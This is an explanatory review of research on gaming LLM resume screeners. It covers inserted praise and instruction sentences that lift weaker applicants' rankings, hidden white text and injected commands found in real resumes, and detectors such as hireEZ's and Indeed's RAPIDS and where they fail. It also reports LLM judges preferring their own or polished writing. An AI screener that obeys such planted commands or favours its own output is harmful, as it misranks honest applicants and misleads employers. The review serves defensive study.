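Praise raised the same weaker applicants in only 41% of DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings, but their average gain across all rankings was 3.0 places. When praise did help, it therefore moved them up by at least 7.4 places on average, nearly to the top. The effect may have varied this much because the researchers put the sentence of praise near the top of the resume in some rounds and near the bottom in others.

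An employer should not rely on real differences between applicants to protect its ranking. Both models were given the same resumes and instructions, yet one was far easier to manipulate, much as in Mu and colleagues' tests of hidden commands.

The experiment covers one job, and "quality" means only years of experience. The resumes also share a template, so in an equal pool little besides the added sentence distinguished them. Baxi and colleagues did not test a harmless sentence, so for DeepSeek-V3.2 any extra sentence might have helped. But the instruction helped weaker applicants much more than praise did, so its content must have mattered there.

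### When several applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues then let more applicants in an equal pool add the same sentence. They tried every group of a given size, which for five manipulators out of ten means 252 groups in each of 30 rounds. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rank gain and the success rate fell steadily as the group grew, and both were close to zero once about 80% of the applicants had added the sentence. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern for the instruction but responded little to praise at any group size.

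Much of the decline in rank gain is arithmetic. Suppose *k* of the ten applicants add the sentence and all of them end up ahead of everyone else. They fill places 1 to *k*, which average (*k* + 1)/2, so

average rank gain = 5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2

The gain is 4.5 places with one manipulator, 2.5 with five, 1 with eight and 0 with ten. It shrinks even though the screener stays just as easy to fool.

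When *k* applicants manipulate their resumes successfully, each honest applicant loses *k*/2 places on average. If eight of ten applicants do so, the other two finish ninth and tenth, an average of four places lower than they otherwise would. The study did not measure these losses. Even if the manipulators gain little, honest applicants can lose several places, and may have to manipulate their own resumes to keep their position.

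Random reshuffling probably can't explain the 86% success rate for a single manipulator. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had reshuffled equal applicants at random each time, about 45% of them would still have risen when everyone used the sentence. The success rate instead fell to near zero, which suggests that random reshuffling was rare.

In mixed pools, the researchers let either the stronger or the weaker applicants add the sentence, but never both. If all five stronger applicants use it, they cannot gain places because they already hold the top five. If all five weaker applicants use it, each could still gain five places by overtaking the stronger group. With praise, however, the weaker applicants' gains fell quickly toward zero as more of them used it, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must still have given weight to experience. The instruction gave weaker applicants larger gains when few of them used it, but these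 also shrank as more did.

### The same evidence in five presentations

Most applicants who improve their wording shorten sentences, change the layout or ask a chatbot to make the text sound more professional, without praising themselves or instructing the screener. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao tested whether changes like these alter a screener's decisions when the evidence stays the same.

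They took 17 occupations from O*NET, the US government's database of jobs and the skills they require. For each occupation they created two qualified applicants, two borderline ones and two underqualified ones, or 102 in all. They then wrote each applicant's resume in five ways:

- with bullet points, as the original version
- with redundant summary sentences
- in paragraphs
- in the polished style of an AI writing tool
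- with the kind of disorder that appears when software extracts text from a complicated page

A program checked all 510 versions before scoring and rejected any that lost a required fact, gained an unsupported skill or revealed the applicant's level; 505 passed. This check is stricter than relying on instructions to a writing tool, but it could miss a change such as "helped with" becoming "led".

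Each model scored the resumes one at a time, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. They measured how often the stronger applicant got the higher score, which is close to criterion validity except that ties count as failures. They also measured how often the decision between two applicants changed when both resumes switched from the original presentation to another. Where the researchers tried two set-ups for a model, the table reports the better one.

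| Model | Stronger applicant scores higher | Decisions that change with presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B was much better than Llama 3.2 3B at recognizing the stronger applicant, but its decisions were no more stable.

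The format of the request also made a large difference. When the researchers wrapped it in the markers that chat models see in training, Llama 3.1 8B's validity rose from 62% to 78% and Gemma's from 29% to 58%. But Gemma's decisions also became less stable, with changes rising from 36% to 46%.

Chen and Xiao call the changed decisions reversals, which makes them sound worse than many probably were. A tie that becomes a one-point lead also counts as a change. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two applicants are at the same level, so a small lead for either one means little. Chen and Xiao also don't report how often decisions change when the same text is scored twice, so some of the instability may be random. Some changes may also correct earlier mistakes.

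The study always changes the presentation of both resumes in a pair together, so the results show only that the decision depends on presentation. They can't show how much someone gains by polishing a resume when a competitor does not, which is the comparison that matters most to an applicant.

Results for each presentation are available only for Qwen2.5 7B. Disordered text changed 47% of its decisions, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and redundant sentences 25%. Qwen was one of the weaker models, so the order may differ for other models. If the order holds, bad text extraction could affect an honest applicant more than a competitor's polished prose would. All six models are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models may change fewer decisions.

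### Do models prefer their own writing?

If an applicant and an employer use the same language model, the model may judge its own writing. Researchers call a model's tendency to favor its own text self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for it using 2,245 real resumes written before language models were common. They removed the summary at the top of each resume and had nine models write a new one from the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's, without seeing the rest of the resume.

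The best-known result is that the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. An earlier version of the abstract, quoted on an economics blog in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), gave 68% to 88%. These figures are easy to misread because they are differences between two selection rates:

self-preference = (share of choices for its own text) − (share of choices for the other text)

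The two shares add up to 100%, so a self-preference of 82% means that the model chose its own summary 91% of the time.

Much of this preference may be reasonable. In one example, the applicant's summary mentions a wish to work in customer service, a friendly attitude and some experience with network problems. GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages, Microsoft Office and several past jobs, so it gives more information to a judge that sees only the summaries. The researchers adjusted for length, tone and similar features, but these don't fully measure how much relevant information a summary contains. In a normal screening, the judge would also have the rest of both resumes, which would contain the same facts.

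To address part of this problem, Xu and colleagues ran a second test in which the models could only polish the applicant's own summary and were told to keep every fact. The table shows how often each model chose its own version in the two tests, calculated from the researchers' adjusted estimates.

| Model | Own new summary over the applicant's | Own polished version over the applicant's |
|---|---|---|
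| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 47% |

The larger models still usually chose their own polished version, so extra information was not the only reason. But a model could make the same choice because it favors clear prose, or machine-written prose from any model.

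Comparisons between models help separate these explanations. When GPT-4o judged polished summaries, it chose its own only 37% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B's and 39% against DeepSeek-V3's. The other two models chose their own versions over GPT-4o's 67% and 62% of the time. All three models, including GPT-4o, therefore tended to prefer the other models' polishing to GPT-4o's. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama were compared with each other, each chose its own version slightly more often, at 54% and 53%.

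If two judges had the same taste and no self-preference, their shares would add up to 100% for each pair of models. The actual totals are 101%, 104% and 107%. By this rough measure, self-preference adds only a few percentage points, while the preference for polished text over the applicant's original is large. The abstract's claim that models "consistently" prefer their own resumes to those of other models is too strong.

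Experiments outside hiring suggest the same. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and found that when stronger models preferred their own answers, those answers were often better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one. They replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model and measured how often the judge still chose wrongly. If it did so just as often, the cause was poor judgment rather than favoritism. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant after this correction.

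*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test in hiring. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the results from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 0.53 below. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest advantage was only 0.12 points. Self-preference with the CV included was at most 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none.

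This supports the suspicion that judging only summaries exaggerates the effect. But the two studies are not directly comparable. A model wrote every letter in the newer one, so it can't show what happens to people who write their own.

Small differences can still cost someone a place on a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 strongest applicants for a job letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another. When everyone used the same model, random variation alone pushed about two of the strong applicants out of the top half. The worst combination of models displaced another 1.8, roughly doubling the number.

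Measured features of the writing explained nearly all the differences between writers. Similarity to the job advert helped most by far, followed by readability. GPT-4o mini echoed the advert more than any other writer and came second when judges saw only the letter, but it fell slightly below average when they also saw the CV. Its letters seem to have benefited from the same response to job terms that keyword stuffing exploits. The researchers told the writers not to invent credentials, but some letters may still have contained unsupported claims, as Takano's rewritten resumes did.

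Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist in which a model chose four of ten summaries, five written by applicants and five it had written for the same people. Across 24 occupations, the model's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen than the applicants', with the largest gaps in jobs such as sales and accounting. The models in this test were not given work histories either, so the advantage in real hiring is probably smaller.

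Two remedies reduced the models' preference for their own new summaries. Telling them to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text lowered it from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. Combining each model with the two smallest Llama models in a majority vote lowered both figures to 30% or less. But those two small models had chosen almost at random between the summaries, so they may have diluted good judgments along with the bias. An employer would need to check that the panel's criterion validity had not fallen too.

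### Is polish a fair signal?

Good writing is a qualification for some jobs. An employer hiring a copywriter wants clear prose, so a polished resume and a clumsy one that list the same experience are not an equal pair in Castleman and colleagues' sense. They would be an equal pair for a warehouse job. The data-analyst job falls somewhere between, because analysts write reports but employers mainly need them to get the numbers right.

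Even for a copywriter, polish is good evidence only if the applicant produced it. Writing a strong application used to take skill and time, so employers could learn something about the applicant from it. Pagan and colleagues cite research by Galdin and Silbert on the job site Freelancer.com, which found that AI writing removes much of this information and causes high-ability workers to be hired 19% less often. This suggests that polish was once a useful signal in that market, but a screener that still rewards it is rewarding something nearly anyone can now get from a chatbot.

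Some recruiters would reply that careless writing is a bad sign in any job, particularly when free tools can correct it. This is reasonable for a resume full of spelling mistakes, but less so when the mistakes come from text extraction or when the applicant writes in a second language for a job that needs little writing.

Confident language is an even worse guide, because some good workers hedge for good reasons. A scientist who writes that a result "may" hold is often being accurate. Penalizing hedges could also affect men and women differently. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. That gap is small, so the penalty would probably hurt women only slightly on average, but it could badly hurt people who hedge heavily.

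An employer that needs good writers can ask for a short piece written under supervision and score it separately. The screener then has no reason to give extra credit for style when it assesses someone's experience with SQL.

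## Hidden text in real applications: how it is found and how common it is

Hidden text is easier to detect than an invented job because the file contains words that a reader can't see on the page. The best figures on how many applicants hide text also come from detectors that look for this mismatch.

The largest count comes from Zhang and colleagues, who worked with the hiring platform hireEZ. The platform supplied 196,682 resumes without names or contact details. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems (databases where employers store applications) and go back to July 2019.

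### Comparing the file with the page

The researchers built two detectors. The first, which they call the Hybrid Cascade Detector, is a layout detector. It takes four measurements of each piece of text in a PDF: the size of the letters, the difference between their colour and the background, the variation in brightness around them, and the share of the area that shows any ink. Computers store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, so the difference between two colours is a distance:

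colour distance = √((*r*₁ − *r*₂)² + (*g*₁ − *g*₂)² + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)²)

Black text on a white page has a colour distance of about 442, and text in the same colour as the page has a distance of 0. About 2% of resumes contain text that fails one of the four tests. GPT-5 then receives only the suspicious passages and classifies each as an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as part of a watermark. The detector flags a resume if at least one passage is classified as deliberate.

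The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, makes an image of every page, extracts the stored text separately and gives both to GPT-5, which looks for words that are in the text but not in the images. This can catch hiding methods that no rule covers. But the model has to process the whole document, which takes longer, costs more and makes the model more likely to miss something in a long resume.

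| | Layout detector | Image detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per resume | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per resume | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost of 200,000 resumes | $20 | $2,680 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 86.1% | 92.7% |

### How often the detectors are right

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on the job-matching resumes and got valid results from both for 62,029. They attribute the failures on the remaining quarter mainly to timeouts on unusually long resumes, such as those over 20 pages. That seems unlikely to account for so many failures, and the detectors' accuracy on these resumes is unknown.

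The researchers then checked samples by hand. They counted a flag as correct if the text was in the file, was hardly visible to a reader, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

| Result | Resumes | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flagged it | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the layout detector flagged it | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image detector flagged it | 85 | 85 | 41 |
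| Neither flagged it | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The precision figures are calculated from this table. The layout detector flagged 793 resumes, of which an estimated 683 or so were flagged correctly (517 + 0.6 × 276), a precision of about 86.1%. Its false flags were mostly caused by decorative text, watermark fragments and oddly formatted headers and footers. The image detector's false flags occurred when GPT-5 marked plainly visible text as missing from the page.

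About 110 of the layout detector's flags were therefore wrong, a false alarm rate of 0.18% among the roughly 61,300 resumes in which the researchers know of no deliberately hidden text. Even so, an employer that rejected everyone the detector flagged would turn away one innocent person for every six who had hidden text.

An employer could avoid most of these mistakes by acting only when both detectors agree, since all 100 such cases that the researchers checked were correct. The employer would need to run the image detector only on files that the layout detector flags. For 100,000 resumes, the layout detector would cost about $10, and running the image detector on the roughly 1,300 flagged resumes would cost another $17. However, the employer would miss about 29% of the hidden text that the two detectors found between them.

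Even a confirmed case may not be deliberate. In a Duke University press release, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), one of the researchers says that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. The detectors can't distinguish these applicants from those who hid text on purpose, so a recruiter should ask the applicant before treating hidden text as dishonesty.

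### Why general detectors failed

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing detectors, designed to find injected commands in any kind of text, on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it also flagged more than 9,000 of the 9,900 clean resumes, so its warnings didn't help identify the resumes with hidden text.

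These detectors process only the extracted text, where a hidden list of programming tools looks the same as a visible one. Resumes are also long, so the general detectors can easily miss one added sentence.

The comparison is a little unfair to PromptGuard and PromptArmor. Roughly 90 of the 100 resumes probably contained hidden lists but no commands, so finding five or seven may be a decent result for detectors designed to find commands. The test also can't show how much better the new detectors are, because the researchers picked the 100 from resumes that both new detectors had flagged and the 9,900 from resumes that both had cleared. The new detectors would therefore have had perfect scores.

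### Is 1% a minimum?

To measure how common hidden text is, Zhang and colleagues ran the layout detector on all 196,682 resumes. It flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% for the job-matching resumes and 0.91% for those from tracking systems. The researchers call this a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some cases.

But the detector also flags some resumes by mistake, which inflates the figure. If 86.1% of all 2,030 flags are correct, about 1,750 are real cases, or 0.89% of resumes. The manual checks covered only job-matching resumes, so the precision could differ for the older ones.

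The 1% figure is a true minimum only if the missed cases outnumber the false flags. The evidence on missed cases is the sample of 100 resumes that neither detector flagged, in which the researchers found nothing. If the detectors miss hidden text in a share *m* of the resumes they clear, then

probability of finding none in 100 = (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰

This stays above 5% until *m* reaches about 3%. A 3% miss rate would mean about 1,800 more cases among the 61,151 cleared resumes and put the true rate in this group at about 4%. So the sample rules out a very high rate, but it can't show whether the detectors missed almost nothing or most of the hidden text.

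It also can't show whether 1% is a minimum. Of the resumes that both detectors processed, the layout detector flagged 793, but the two detectors together found an estimated 724 real cases. The published method therefore gives a minimum only if both detectors missed at least 69 more real cases, or about one in every 880 resumes they cleared. At that rate, a sample of 100 cleared resumes would include no missed cases 89% of the time, and the researchers would need to check about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

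The overlap between the detectors gives a rough estimate of the missed cases. Biologists count fish in a similar way, by catching some twice and seeing how many turn up both times. If the two detectors miss cases independently of each other, then

cases both missed = (real cases only the layout detector found) × (real cases only the image detector found) / (cases both found)

This gives 166 × 41 / 517, or about 13, far fewer than 69. The independence assumption is doubtful, though. Both detectors start from text extracted from the PDF and rely on GPT-5 to judge intent, so they probably miss some of the same cases, and the true number is likely above 13. On this evidence the best estimate is still about 1%, but the real figure could be slightly lower or considerably higher.

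### The rise in 2024 and the fall since

According to the paper's abstract, hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the paper's figures show a rise followed by a fall. In the tracking-system resumes, the layout detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% in every half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025, within the earlier range. The job-matching resumes begin in July 2024, near the peak, and the flagged share fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0% by late 2025.

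False alarms may make the 2024 rise look smaller than it was. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.18% of resumes throughout, the real share roughly doubled, from about 0.5% to about 1%.

Kingery reports that the numbers "rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025". This refers to the estimated number of resumes with hidden text each month, which depends on how many resumes the product handles:

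number with hidden text = (share with hidden text) × (all resumes)

If the share of applications with hidden text fell from 1.5% to 1.0% while their number rose sevenfold, the total number of applications must have grown about tenfold. More employers may have joined the platform, or each may have received more applications. The increase means more work for hireEZ, but it does not mean applicants became more likely to hide text.

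The cause of the 2024 peak is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people had heard about prompt injection after several incidents in 2023, including strange behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. That would explain a rise in hidden commands, but most of the hidden text contained no commands. Publicity about hidden keywords seems a better explanation. *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (Schneier, 2023) relayed a Washington Post report about applicants who pasted keywords or whole job descriptions into their resumes, and Fortune (2024) described the trick as an old one that had resurfaced.

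Zhang and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred because applicants became more worried about getting caught. A change in the mix of employers or job boards that supply the tracking systems could also explain it, and nobody has tested either explanation.

### What applicants hide

A language model sorted the hidden passages into data injection and instruction injection. Data injection made up 90.5% of cases in the job-matching resumes and 95.7% in those from tracking systems. Lists of skills were the most common kind. Other applicants hid work experience, degrees and certificates, or requirements copied word for word from the job description. Some of these resumes date from 2019, before language-model screeners were common, so those applicants were presumably trying to get past keyword searches.

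About 60% of the hidden commands combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its task and then dictating a verdict. Another 28% only asked for a good result. Zhang and colleagues found none of the computer-optimized strings that academic researchers use to attack models. Those strings usually look like nonsense to a person. A detector that recognizes only readable commands would therefore not have missed any in this collection for being unreadable, though applicants could adopt the stronger methods later.

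Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that commands are rare, occurring in about 0.11% of the job-matching resumes and 0.04% of the tracking-system resumes, or about 140 of the 196,682. Kingery's press release opens by stating that 1% of resumes contained "concealed instructions", which is more than ten times too high. Commands are more common in the newer collection, so they may be becoming more popular, but the two collections also come from different kinds of employers and sources.

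The rate of hidden text does not differ much between groups of applicants. In the job-matching resumes, it was 1.26% for people with master's degrees, 1.07% for those with bachelor's degrees, and 0.56% for those with doctorates, though the doctorate figure is based on only seven cases. Engineering and information technology had the most cases because they had so many applicants, and their rates were close to average. By work experience, the rate was highest among people with 15 to 20 years, at 1.40%. An employer that checked this group more closely would examine about 70 people for each one it caught.

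### Whether the hidden text worked

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether hidden text helped applicants, because they had no record of who got interviews and chose not to experiment on live hiring systems. One of the researchers told Duke's press office that such attacks "would have been completely effective" a few years ago, but the study provides no evidence for this, and success rates in experiments by Mu and colleagues varied enormously between models.

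Evidence from the wider web suggests that many injected commands fail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) studied commands that people had placed on real web pages and found that models obeyed them at most 8% of the time. Smaller models reading plain text obeyed most often, and models obeyed less often when the input kept the structure of the page. A screener that sorts a resume into fields may get some of the same protection. But web commands have many aims, so the rate for commands written to fool a screener could be higher.

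Most success stories come from the press. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a psychology graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden commands. If the commands had made no difference, a gap this large favouring them would occur by chance only about once in 200 cases. But the jobs and the time of year also changed, and people whose trick worked are more likely to talk to a reporter. The same article mentions a consultant who got five interviews but was rejected at least once by a recruiter who found the hidden text.

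### Searching for commands at Indeed

Because commands are so rare, a company has to search a great many resumes to find them. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) describes a system built for this at the job site Indeed, which processes millions of resumes a day. The system analyzes only the extracted text, not the page's appearance, so it can find both hidden and visible commands but can't tell a hidden list of skills from a visible one.

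A small language model with about 600 million parameters checks every resume first. It clears most of them in under 30 milliseconds and passes the rest to a larger model, GPT-5 mini, for the final decision. The small model started as Sentinel-v2, a general detector that found only 2% of the commands in a test with artificial examples.

To improve the small model, the researchers collected 737 commands from real resumes, wrote about 40 more, and had another model turn these into 10,000 variations. They inserted the variations into real resumes, often in disguised form, and trained the small model to separate them from untouched resumes. Training took less than an hour and cost $1 to $2. Afterwards, the small model found 95% of the commands, including many with disguises that were not in its training data.

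For everyday use, the researchers set the small model to flag resumes more readily, so that it catches 99% of the artificial commands. At this setting it passes about 3.5% of harmless resumes to GPT-5 mini, so the larger model reads about one resume in 28. The table shows results for 1,945 real resumes that people had checked, 168 of which contained commands. The costs include the fees for the larger model but not the computers that run the small one.

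| System | Commands found, out of 168 | False alarms, out of 1,777 | Average time | Cost per million resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 35 banned phrases | 62 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 alone | 167 | 7 | 5.3 seconds | $2,236 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 166 | 7 | 2.4 seconds | $389 |
| RAPIDS (small model, then GPT-5 mini) | 165 | 3 | 0.1 seconds | $13.70 |

RAPIDS found commands almost as well as GPT-5 mini alone, at about 3.5% of the cost. It also raised fewer false alarms, because the small model had already cleared some resumes that GPT-5 mini would have wrongly flagged. The list of banned phrases found 37% of the real commands but only 0.2% of the artificial ones, so real applicants seem to disguise their commands much less than the researchers did.

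The test probably makes all the language models look better than they are, because Augey and colleagues found the 168 resumes by having a language model flag suspicious ones for people to check. Commands that language models tend to overlook would rarely have reached the checkers, so the test would not count them as misses.

A smaller share of RAPIDS's flags will also be correct in daily use, because commands made up 9% of the test but only about 0.01% of Indeed's uploads. In a million uploads, about 100 would contain a command and RAPIDS would find about 98. At the test's false alarm rate of 3 in 1,777, it would also flag about 1,700 harmless resumes, so only one flag in 18 would be correct. In the artificial test, RAPIDS made about one false alarm in 2,250 untouched resumes. At that rate, it would make about 440 false alarms per million, and one flag in five or six would be correct. Both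 rates are based on a handful of errors and could be quite inaccurate. Still, an employer that read "98% precision" and rejected every flagged applicant could reject mostly innocent people.

RAPIDS missed 17% of the most basic commands when they were disguised with one common text encoding. Very short pleas to be hired are also hard to catch, because an applicant might mean them sincerely. The system handles only English.

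### Commands at Indeed and hireEZ

Augey and colleagues estimate that at least 0.01% of resumes contain a command, based on a monitoring system that checks 5% of each day's uploads. The hireEZ figures of 0.04% and 0.11% are about 4 and 11 times higher, even though the layout detector finds only hidden commands, while RAPIDS can also count visible ones.

The difference may be partly because Indeed's figure is a lower bound. Its monitoring model will have missed some commands, particularly if the uploads include resumes in languages it handles poorly. False flags probably explain little of the difference, because the text that the layout detector typically flags by mistake, such as watermarks and decorative text, does not look like commands.

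The applicants also differ. Anyone can upload a resume to Indeed, including people looking for work in shops or warehouses, where fewer employers may use screeners. At hireEZ, technology workers made up the largest group of cases. The tracking-system resumes also go back to 2019, when applicants had little reason to write commands to a chatbot, so the 0.04% average may understate the rate in recent years.

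These differences could easily produce a gap this large, though the published figures do not show how much each contributes. In all three sets of figures, the company detected a command in fewer than one resume in 800.

### From 0.01% to 41%

Other published figures are much higher. They count different things, and some are shares of people instead of resumes.

| Who reported it | What they counted | Out of what | Share |
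|---|---|---|---|
| Augey and colleagues | Commands | Resumes uploaded to Indeed | At least 0.01% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden commands | Resumes at hireEZ | 0.04% to 0.11% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hidden commands, skills or experience | Resumes at hireEZ | About 1% |
| Greenhouse, in The Star | "A trick" | Resumes reviewed in the first half of 2025 | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, in The Star | Hidden text | Resumes scanned with AI | About 10% |

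Greenhouse's 1% matches the hireEZ result, but it is unclear whether they measure the same thing. The Star reports only that the resumes "contained a trick". Entrepreneur repeats the figure as the share containing messages in white text, a narrower claim than Greenhouse's.

ManpowerGroup, a large staffing firm, finds hidden text in about 100,000 resumes a year, or about 10% of those it scans with AI. Some of this text may be accidental, such as remnants of a template. But accidents can't fully explain the high rate, because the hireEZ layout rules flagged only about 2% of resumes even before GPT-5 removed the accidental cases. ManpowerGroup may use stricter rules, or scan mainly the kinds of applications in which hidden text is common. The same person may also apply for many jobs through a staffing firm, and one file sent 30 times could count as 30 resumes.

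Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) reports that 22% of US hiring managers had caught an applicant hiding commands in a resume. This is a share of managers rather than resumes, and each manager sees many resumes, so it can be much higher than the rates the detectors found. If 1% of resumes contain hidden text, the chance of finding at least one in *n* resumes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 22% after 25 resumes. If only 0.1% contain a command, it takes about 250. A busy manager could read that many in a few months, so the survey is compatible with even the low figures from detectors.

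The same survey found that 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters. This is much harder to reconcile with the detectors. If people who hide text send as many applications as everyone else, then

share of resumes with hidden text = (share of applicants who hide text) × (share of their resumes that contain it)

If 41% of applicants used hidden text but only 1% of resumes contained it, each of those applicants would have to use it in about one application in 41. Someone who has gone to the trouble of adding hidden text would more likely keep sending the same file. Even if 4% of resumes contained hidden text, the highest share consistent with the manual check, those applicants would be using it in only about one application in ten.

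The detectors could have missed a lot, but the survey answers are probably the bigger problem. Greenhouse's release uses the term "prompt injections", which some people may have taken to include ordinary keywords or a chatbot's help with a resume. Others may have said yes without knowing the term, as some of Levashina and colleagues' candidates did, though those candidates had an incentive to say yes because they were trying to get a job.

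Surveys about dishonesty in general disagree even more. In Monster's *The Credibility Gap*, 13% of more than 1,000 US job seekers admitted to recently lying or including misleading information on a resume. In GCheck's *93% of Job Seekers Lie During the Hiring Process* (2026), a press release from a company that sells background checks, 93% of 1,500 recent job seekers admitted to embellishing or lying. GCheck's figure covers the whole hiring process and includes embellishment, so a flattering answer in an interview could count. Most such claims are made in visible text or never written down, and neither hireEZ detector would flag them.

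## When many applicants inflate their applications

Inflating an application means raising its score without becoming better qualified, whether by keyword stuffing, false claims or polish. An employer that suspects inflation can demand higher scores, and applicants can respond by inflating more. Baxi and colleagues found that the gain from an added sentence falls as more applicants use it, but the employer in their experiment never changed its rule. Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies the choices of both sides.

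### Inflating when it pays

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, but parents who learned this could fill the attic with unread books.

The researchers treat such cases as a game. In hiring terms, the employer publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 to applications it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. An applicant with true features *x* can present features *y* instead, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and chooses *y* to maximize

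payoff = *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Acceptance is worth 2 more to an applicant than rejection, so one who would otherwise fail inflates only if inflating costs less than 2. The employer wants its decision to match the applicant's true features, so it can tolerate inflation as long as the right people pass.

Here is an example with simpler numbers. Suppose an interview is worth 1 to an applicant, and each point of inflation costs 0.1 in effort and risk. An applicant with a true score *s* who faces a bar *b* inflates if

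0.1 × (*b* − *s*) < 1

so anyone less than ten points below the bar inflates. Suppose also that people with true scores of 70 or more are qualified. With the bar at 70, unqualified people with scores above 60 can inflate and pass, so the employer moves the bar to 80.

| True score | Willing to inflate? | Bar at 70 | Bar at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | Yes | Passes, at a cost of 0.5 | Fails, because inflating would cost 1.5 |
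| 72 | Yes | Passes without inflating | Passes, at a cost of 0.8 |
| 75 | No | Passes | Fails |
| 85 | No | Passes | Passes |

If all applicants inflated whenever it was worth it to them, the higher bar would work well, because it would pass the same people as a bar of 70 with no inflation, those with true scores above 70. But many of them would have to go to the trouble of inflating their applications, when they used to pass honestly. If some applicants stay honest, the higher bar also turns away an honest applicant with a true score of 75 while passing one with 72 who inflates.

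The best bar depends on how many people inflate. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly from 50 to 90, and a share *p* of them are willing to inflate. For any bar *b* from 70 to 80:

unqualified people who pass = 25 × *p* × (80 − *b*)

false rejections = 25 × (1 − *p*) × (*b* − 70)

If half the applicants are willing to inflate, the two kinds of error total 125 wherever the employer sets the bar, because raising it replaces unqualified people who pass with an equal number of honest people who fail. If a fifth are willing, there are 50 errors with the bar at 70 and 200 with it at 80. If four-fifths are willing, there are 200 errors with the bar at 70 and 50 with it at 80. An employer that considers both errors equally bad should therefore raise the bar only if more than half its applicants would inflate.

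Hardt and colleagues showed how to efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples when the costs of gaming have a simple structure, as with the price of extra books. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. But the employer needs at least a rough idea of what inflating an application costs applicants, which is hard to estimate in hiring because it includes each person's reluctance to lie.

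### Inflation and real improvement

Some of the ways applicants respond to a screener benefit the employer. If the purchasing assistant learns SQL because the job description asks for it, both the score and the assistant's ability to do the job improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study how a rule can encourage this kind of effort instead of gaming when the evaluator sees only the results and not how people spend their time.

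Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. The same numbers can be applied to hiring. Suppose the employer uses a resume score and a short skills test. An hour learning SQL adds 2 points to each. An hour rewording the resume adds 3 points to the resume score alone, and an hour memorizing leaked answers adds 3 points to the test score alone.

If only the resume counts, rewording wins by 3 points to 2. If both count equally, learning SQL wins by 4 points to 3, even though it is not the fastest way to raise either score. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that some weighting of the two scores makes learning the best choice exactly when

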